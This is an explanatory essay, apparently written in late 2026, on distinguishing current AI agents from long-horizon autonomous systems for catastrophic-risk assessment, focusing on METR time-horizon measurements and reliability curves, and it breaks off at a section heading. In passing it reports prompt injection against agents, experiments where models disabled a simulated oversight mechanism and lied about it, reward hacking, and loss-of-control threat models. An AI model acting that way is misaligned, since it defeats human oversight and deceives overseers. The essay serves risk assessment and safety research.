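# How to tell current AI systems from long-horizon autonomous ones when assessing catastrophic risk

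## AI agents, catastrophic harm and why a line is drawn

Assessments of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often separate the AI systems people use today from long-horizon autonomous systems. As a working definition, a long-horizon autonomous system completes projects that would take skilled people weeks or more, in real conditions, without a person checking the steps. The distinction matters because many of the catastrophes researchers describe require a system to carry out a long plan while people have repeated chances to notice and stop it. A system that loses track of its task after an hour could not do that. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, partly because the terms "agentic", "autonomous" and "long-horizon" name different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

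### How a model becomes an agent

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but doesn't run programs or send messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system OpenAI built by adding a chat interface, web access and other components.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service, so that it can take a series of actions towards a task and see their results. Software called a scaffold connects the model to the tools, gives it a memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold first gives the model a goal and a description of the tools. The model then writes a next step, such as a command to run a program's tests. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to what the model reads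 next, and the model writes another step. The loop continues until the task is complete, it reaches a limit or a person stops it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, summarise an agent design called ReAct as this kind of cycle, in which the agent assesses, acts, observes and reassesses.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisations, counts a system as an agent only if it has a loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars also have loops, as the report acknowledges. Language-model agents are more general, since one model can move from debugging software to customer service if someone changes its tools and instructions.

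The loop also changes the consequences of a mistake, because an agent bases its next step on the wrong answer, whereas a wrong answer in a chat has no effect until a person acts on it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or leak private data.

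Agents in late 2026 write software, assist with research, handle customer service and shop online, though their competence still varies a good deal between domains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent system that became popular during the year and raised security concerns. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) report a more demanding case in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. At Salesforce AI Research, they asked an agent to reproduce a published machine-learning result and let it work for ten days, with a person attending once a day. The agent went through 211 cycles of waking, deciding and acting. Its working context reset 47 times, and each time it resumed from files it had written earlier. It ran about 40 experiments, handed work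 to more than 400 subordinate sessions, referred 25 matters to the person, and reproduced the result. Nijkamp and colleagues call this an existence proof, which seems right, because one successful run cannot show how often similar runs would fail.

### Capability, propensity and access

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of human control would require a system with capabilities that could undermine control, a propensity, or tendency, to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on access, meaning the networks, accounts, money and authority to act that the system's surroundings let it reach.

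The same report describes laboratory experiments that show why capability, propensity and access each need their own evidence. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. This is fair evidence of a capability, though a crude one. It is weaker evidence of a propensity, because the instruction was much of the reason the models acted this way. It shows almost nothing about access, because the oversight mechanism wasn't real.

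Of the three, access is the easiest for people to change. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) base their recommendations on access because they consider capabilities and propensities too poorly understood to rely on. They distinguish a system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (the resources through which it could affect the world) and its permissions (what it has authority to do with those resources). For example, a connection to a company database is an affordance, and making it read-only limits the system's permissions. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such restrictions leave a gap, because people act on what a system writes, so even a text-only system can have large effects.

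### What counts as catastrophic

Definitions of catastrophe range from about 50 deaths to human extinction, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on severe risks, sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, uses the Californian figures, so the company works with two definitions whose dollar thresholds differ more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers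 to harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Sienicki and Sienicki study only human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future.

OpenAI's larger figures make a reasonable floor, so the working definition of catastrophic harm here is harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or is worse. The choice of floor affects the assessment, because an automated cyberattack could meet California's threshold and still fall far short of this one. Those who argue that AI could cause extinction also have to explain why people scattered across the globe would fail to intervene, adapt or survive, and evidence that a system could do serious damage is not enough to show this. Anyone who concludes that current systems cannot cause a catastrophe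 therefore has to state which kind they mean.

How the harm comes about matters as much as its size. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system. Loss of control means that AI systems are acting outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Long-horizon autonomy affects these two risks very differently. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon can supply the goal, the patience and the laboratory work, and mainly needs good answers from the system. A system that escapes human control has no reliable human partner and would have to keep acting despite opposition.

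Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons, evasion of a developer's or user's control, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. A thief who launches an agent and leaves it running unsupervised has misused it, and may be unable to stop it.

Loss of control can occur without a long-horizon agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control passive when people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer oversee the result. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) studies only the active form, in which a system resists oversight and seeks more freedom of action. The paper also distinguishes control from alignment. A system is aligned with its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend.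 A misaligned system may still be under control if the safeguards around it hold.

### What people use the line for

People most often use the line to argue that present risk is low. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous operation that loss of control would require. It reported that they consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. This is an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the abilities a catastrophe would need. It requires an upper limit on what the system can do, which tests seldom provide because a better scaffold may draw out more. It also goes out of date quickly. The ten-day campaign at Salesforce took place later that year, and the report's description of agents that lose track of longer tasks no longer fits the best of them. The campaign does not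 overturn the report's conclusion, because reproducing a result with a cooperative person on hand is far easier than operating for weeks against people who want to stop you.

Companies also use the line as a trigger for safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Once systems reach it, a developer should make a strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The policy allows that argument to rest heavily on the systems' limited capabilities at first, so the safeguard meant to replace inability arguments can still depend on one. In OpenAI's legal framework, the tiers for loss of control rise from reliable multi-step work to autonomous operation over extended periods. A trigger is useful only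 if it takes effect early, so developers have reason to be cautious when they are uncertain. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

The line also helps forecasters estimate when future risks will arise. They need a quantity that grows steadily enough to extrapolate, which is a large part of why task length gets so much attention. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that the threat of loss of control will grow significantly within a couple of years, because capabilities will probably keep following established trends and companies and governments will have growing incentives to use AI systems in high-stakes settings. Only the capability trend is a property of the systems, so even a well-fitted curve of task length doesn't account for the incentives.

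### Why a single label fails

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent a day's work in a closed test environment. The agent has no network connection or passwords, nobody approves its individual steps, and an engineer deletes the environment in the evening. This system is both "agentic" and "autonomous". Now suppose someone gives the same model a funded bank account, email and cloud accounts, and no supervisor. Both words describe this system equally well, and the model would get the same score on a test of coding ability because its skills haven't changed. But if the closed environment holds, the worst likely result there is a wasted day, while the agent with money and accounts could hire people, rent computers and keep running after its owner had stopped checking on it.

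Autonomy and horizon, measured separately, distinguish AI systems better than a single label does. Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy as the share of decisions an agent makes without a person, and horizon as the length of the trajectory it must sustain to reach its goal, measured in actions, units of text or elapsed time. (The more common measure, task horizon, is the time skilled people would need for the same work. An agent may do a week of human work in an hour.) According to Nijkamp and colleagues, long horizons are hard because the work can exceed the text the model can take in at once, or outlast a single computer process, the interval between a person's check-ins or the time until a component breaks. The scaffold has to handle these interruptions at high autonomy, whereas a person does so at low autonomy.

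| System | Horizon | Autonomy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers one question | One reply | Low: a person decides what to do with the answer | Only through the reader |
| Coding assistant on a month-long project, with human approval of every change | Long | Low | The project's code |
| Coding agent in a closed test environment | A day | High within the task | Nothing outside the environment |
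| Research agent of Nijkamp and colleagues | Ten days | High, with daily human attention and some decisions reserved for the person | Shared computers, under a fixed budget |
| The same coding model with money, accounts and no supervisor | Open-ended | High | Money, accounts, the internet |

The access column belongs to neither axis, and yet it accounts for much of the difference between the two coding agents. Sienicki and Sienicki include it in a longer list. They describe autonomous systems along five dimensions:

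- capability, or competence at the relevant tasks;
- autonomy, or how far the system selects and executes actions with limited human intervention;
- access, or the channels through which it can affect anything;
- persistence, or how long and how continuously the process runs;
- strategic competence, or the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to revise plans accordingly.

They write a system's potential for consequential action as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), where X is access and the other letters stand for the remaining dimensions in order. They leave the function g unspecified, so the formula assigns no weights and does not imply that every factor must be high. For the risk that a misaligned system acts on its own, they also include how far its behaviour departs from the intended objectives and how weak the surrounding safeguards are.

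Sienicki and Sienicki warn against reading the five dimensions as a checklist, since a catastrophe need not involve all of them. A malicious person could get help from a system with hardly any autonomy, and one brief action could do lasting damage without a long operation or elaborate plan. The lack of one dimension, such as persistence, therefore rules out some routes to catastrophe but doesn't show that a system is safe.

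Six properties are candidates for the line between current systems and long-horizon autonomous ones:

- Length of task is the amount of work, in skilled-human time, that a system can complete.
- Reliability is how often it succeeds at work of that length.
- Performance on messy work is how well it copes when goals are vague, other people are involved and no program can check the result.
- Independence from oversight is how long it works, or how many actions it takes, between the points at which a person checks it.
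- Self-sustained operation is the ability to keep running without human support, which includes paying for computing power and recovering from interruption. It is a narrower idea than persistence in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, which also covers a process that an organisation keeps running.
- Goal pursuit is whether the system holds to one objective over a long period, through obstacles and changes of circumstance.

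## How long a task a system can complete

Researchers have measured task length more carefully than most of the other properties, and the best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A task horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a horizon is defined only for a particular population of tasks, which headlines tend to omit. An agent's horizon on METR's software tasks would differ from its horizon on tax returns.

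### Horizon, run time and deployment

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean two hours of unattended work, as METR explains on the page where it posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go where a person would write a piece, run it and revise. The number of actions is therefore also a poor guide to difficulty, and an agent that takes ten thousand steps may be doing something hard or may be stuck.

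Run time can also exceed the horizon by a wide margin. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as able to work on software continuously for 30 hours, while METR put its 50% horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. A commenter in the online thread *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that anyone can make a model run for 30 hours by slowing down its output. Likewise, the ten-day run at Salesforce doesn't establish the agent's horizon on such work, which depends on how long a skilled person would have needed and how often the agent would succeed if the researchers repeated the run.

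A thermostat is an extreme case of a system that runs for a long time but does only short tasks. It works for years without supervision and may take hundreds of thousands of actions, but each one consists of comparing a temperature with a setting and switching the heating on or off, which a person could do in seconds. Ten years of these actions would not count as a ten-year task, because METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. Similarly, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In a typical multi-hour task, such as debugging a complicated system, each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A thermostat would fail METR's tasks at every length, so it has no horizon, regardless of how long it runs.

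### How METR measures it

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 short items, 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity from a set called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. Each is self-contained and has clear criteria for success. A task such as looking up a fact on Google takes about four minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the eight-hour example of writing custom CUDA kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips.

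METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate. The professionals start with no prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the project would often be quicker.

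Next, METR's staff build an agent by connecting a model to a scaffold, try it on a small practice set of tasks, and fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce, and record each attempt as a success or a failure. They also check for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers settle the doubtful cases. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

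METR now has about a thousand results for one agent, spread over tasks of different lengths. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula, which rearranges to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, t/H is 1 and p is one half for any k. METR finds the H and k that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To estimate the margin of error, it randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times, refits the curve each time and measures how much H varies.

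In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. tdko's thread gives the 95% intervals as 1 to 4.5 hours and 8 to 65 minutes. If the odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/H)^k, where H is the 50% horizon, then an 80% success rate means (t/H)^k = 1/4. Using the two horizons in minutes, (25/137)^k = 1/4, so k = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.39/1.70, or about 0.8. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.75. On this curve GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 27% of the time and a 40-hour task about 9% of the time. Because the decline is gradual, anyone who treats the 50% horizon as the limit of an agent's ability will badly underestimate what it can sometimes do.

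An agent with a two-hour horizon, meaning a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, can often do some of those tasks reliably and almost never completes others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated attempts were independent, an agent should get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks, but it does so at 83%. This is a strong reason to test the dangerous task itself when assessing catastrophic risk, because the average success rate is a poor guide to performance on any one task.

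*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles and finds that the logistic curve is a useful summary but doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. An exponential curve, which a constant failure rate would produce, ranks the models in nearly the same order. The two-parameter logistic fit also links the two horizons. Because one value of k has to fit both ends of the curve, better results on tasks that an agent rarely completes can lower its estimated 80% horizon, as METR concedes in *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

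### The results since March 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months between those two models.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. The new suite gave the same models different scores. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes. Growth looked faster because the horizons of recent models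 mostly rose and those of old ones fell. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The long-run figure, which still relied on the old estimates for the earliest models, stayed at 196 days.

Claude Opus 4.6 could then do nearly all the tasks in the new suite at least some of the time. METR first put its 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to about 12 in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software tasks in the suite estimated to take over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the upper end of its curve. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16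 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 included much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did less well on the update's tasks that call for judgement.

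Some press accounts of the update are imprecise. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information and writes that models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR's figure is 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days, and it assumes a success rate of only 50%. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also give the doubling time on the original chart as about four months. The original paper found seven months, and four is the later estimate for models since 2023.

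| Date of estimate | Tasks | System | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour (28 to 94 minutes) | 7 months, for models since 2019 |
| August 2025 | 170 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min (1 to 4.5 hours) | |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min (2.8 to 12 hours) | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
| March 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | |
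| November 2026 | New, longer tasks | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

The rows don't form a single curve. If the 12-hour horizon from February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed 60 hours by November. The measured 27 hours is less than half of that, either because the new tasks are harder for their length or because the 12-hour figure was too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called such forecasts much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite. The November figure is close to Cotra's January guess, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show which guess was better.

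### How far the numbers can move

The choice of tasks matters more than the statistics, and METR estimates that this choice can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem, which seems plausible, but it means that a handful of problems account for 40% of the 12-hour estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's first suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests.

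The shape of the curve also affects the estimates in unexpected ways. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on a task under 15 minutes into a success, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on trivial tasks. A few careless failures on these tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks, and removing them makes the curve steeper again. Across a range of reasonable curves, METR found that the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

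The human task times used to measure horizons are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded. Correcting for this might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

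In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler finds an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the people who worked on a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also calculates that if METR's timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

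The doubling time is much steadier, moving by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is mostly because scaling all the task lengths equally doesn't affect it. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR tended to get stronger engineers for its harder tasks, their fast times would make long tasks look too short, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without data that METR hasn't released.

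This robustness holds only for METR's definition. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same human data to estimate the longest tasks at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A fixed 50% standard doesn't account for the fact that people fail at long tasks too.

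An assessor can rely on the order of magnitude of a system's horizon and on the finding that horizons are growing rapidly. But a policy that takes effect at exactly 16 hours, for example, would require more precision than the method has.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a move from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a move from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two moves are equally hard for AI systems. They used METR's records for 228 tasks and 26 systems to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, based on which systems solved it and how long it takes people. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed any increasing relationship and used the one that best fitted the data.

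Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans predicts well how hard it is for AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, the relationship is nearly flat, so a typical 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a typical two-minute one. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line version did, on all 12 of the measures they used.

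They also report some support for METR's chart. Their model gives each system a general ability score, and these scores, when rescaled, are almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's straight line seems to smooth over the flat stretch and track ability instead. The chart may therefore be a better record of how capable the systems are than of how long a task they can complete, at least for systems with horizons of a few minutes.

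Systems in late 2026 are far beyond the flat stretch. It is unclear whether the roughly straight relationship continues above 30 hours, where the older suite has no tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should. If it flattens again, horizons could rise sharply while the systems barely improve. If it steepens, horizons might barely rise despite a real advance. Human time may also predict very little in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

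Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability* (2026), which is that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. On this view, "horizons double every few months" is a true statement about human working time, but it doesn't follow that "AI is improving exponentially". I think Lewis is correct, but the objection matters less here than it might elsewhere, because for some catastrophes the amount of human work a plan requires is what we want to measure.

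### Whether very long tasks exist

The working definition of a long-horizon autonomous system refers to projects of weeks or more. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that length means much at that scale. Cotra argues that several people could not usefully share a one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but its parts still affect one another, and one person working for a day would probably be fastest. A month-long project divides quite well, and a written plan may even help. Work that would take one person years nearly always consists of smaller milestones that different people can reach in parallel. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may have a real year-long task, but Cotra finds few other candidates.

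If the strong form of this is right, then beyond some length, longer projects require no further ability. Cotra suggests 80 hours, or two working weeks, as an example. Once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project as managers and others could complete the pieces as workers. With good enough records, no single agent would need to understand the whole, and the team could keep making progress on a project of any size. The argument follows from METR's rule about the 1,000 maths problems, under which a year-long project that is really a collection of two-week tasks doesn't count as a year-long task.

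Cotra thinks the strong form is probably false. People who work on a large project benefit a great deal from an intuitive grasp of its purpose, which tickets and planning documents don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need this grasp might itself be a two-month task. An agent with an 80-hour horizon would then fail at the planning, even if it could do the pieces well. Cotra still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheaper and more patient than people and can keep far more detailed records than any human team would.

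Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest, and Cotra puts the horizon for such work at over 100 hours. But these projects were extremely well specified. A C compiler has to follow a published standard, and a converted game has to behave like the original, so much of the planning that worries Cotra had been done before the agents started. The research agent at Salesforce managed a division of labour for ten days, but it too had a published result to aim for, and it could consult a person.

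The word "consistently" is also important in Cotra's description. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, meaning the system is expected to fail at about half of tasks that long, and a manager whose workers failed that often would have to work out which assignments had failed. Even a 50% horizon of 80 hours would fall short of what Cotra describes.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring tasks instead by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A project that would take one programmer a year but that a large team could finish in a month would count as a month-long task. A bug that takes one person an hour to fix would still count as an hour-long task, because extra people would not speed up the work.

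## How often a long task succeeds

The best result that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was a system that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks. Someone still needs to check such a system's work. If an engineer gives it ten of these tasks, each building on the one before, and nobody checks the results in between, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a thousand. Whether a system can work unattended therefore depends on how much its success rate rises on shorter tasks and falls on longer ones.

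### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

The same formula gives the longest task, in steps, that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s: n = ln s / ln p. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps if p is 99%, 693 if p is 99.9%, and 6,931 if p is 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on such a test, but it makes the longest achievable task about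 ten times as long.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. Divide a task that takes a person time t into pieces of length d, and let the agent complete each piece with probability p. There are t/d pieces, so the chance of completing the whole task is S(t) = p^(t/d). The 50% horizon H is the length at which this chance is one half, so p^(H/d) = 1/2 and p = 2^(−d/H). Substituting this for p gives:

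S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

The length of the pieces cancels out, so it makes no difference whether we treat an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. H is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, but measured in human working time rather than clock time. The agent's chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however much it has already done. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is Ord's explanation of why a one-day horizon doesn't become a two-day horizon if the agent keeps going.

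The longest task an agent completes at success rate s is then t = H × log₂(1/s). For a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

- at 80%, t = 0.322 × 27 hours, or about 8.7 hours;
- at 99%, t = 0.0145 × 27 hours, or about 23 minutes;
- at 99.9%, t = 0.00144 × 27 hours, or about 2 minutes.

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by ten. Ord calculated that with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the lag would be a little under two years.

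Ord found that this one-parameter curve fits METR's original data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter logistic curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

### The test against measured horizons

If GPT-5 had a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 137, or 44 minutes. METR's estimate was 25 minutes, but its margin of error includes 44, so this result alone doesn't rule out a constant failure rate. However, the other examples also had shorter 80% horizons than a constant rate implies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's estimate was a little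 over one.

The choice of curve may explain some of this gap. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be 7.8 hours, and the constant rate would imply an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. The measured 80% horizon would be somewhat over two hours, so the gap would nearly disappear, although a single curve might not produce both extremes. Errors in the human timings also lower the 80% horizon, and METR suggests that correcting them might raise it by about 20%.

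In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-rate model and accepted another analyst's finding that a more flexible curve described METR's data better. One way to write that curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^a), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and H is the 50% horizon. When a is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When a is less than 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent fails more often on tasks shorter than H than the constant-rate model predicts for the same H, and succeeds more often on longer ones. The estimates of a were significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while for people a was about 0.37. Calculating a from GPT-5's two horizons alone gives 0.67.

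The table compares three curves for a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The second and third use GPT-5's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon, which nobody has shown to hold for the newest systems.

| Curve | 99.9% horizon | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2 minutes | 23 minutes | 8.7 hours | 90 hours |
| Falling failure rate (a = 0.67) | 5 seconds | 3 minutes | 4.9 hours | 160 hours |
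| METR's logistic curve | 20 seconds | 6 minutes | 4.9 hours | 400 hours |

The curves are close in the middle, where METR has most of its data, and far apart at the ends. According to Ord, when both are fitted to METR's full data, the falling-rate curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve because it is more plausible before seeing the data. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

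Quoting high-reliability horizons in minutes has a further problem. If a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a two-minute one, as Nguyen and Fithian found, length probably isn't what causes the remaining 1% of failures. An assessor can reasonably say that the 99% horizon of the best systems is far below a working day, but shouldn't rely on any particular number of minutes.

### When one error affects the next

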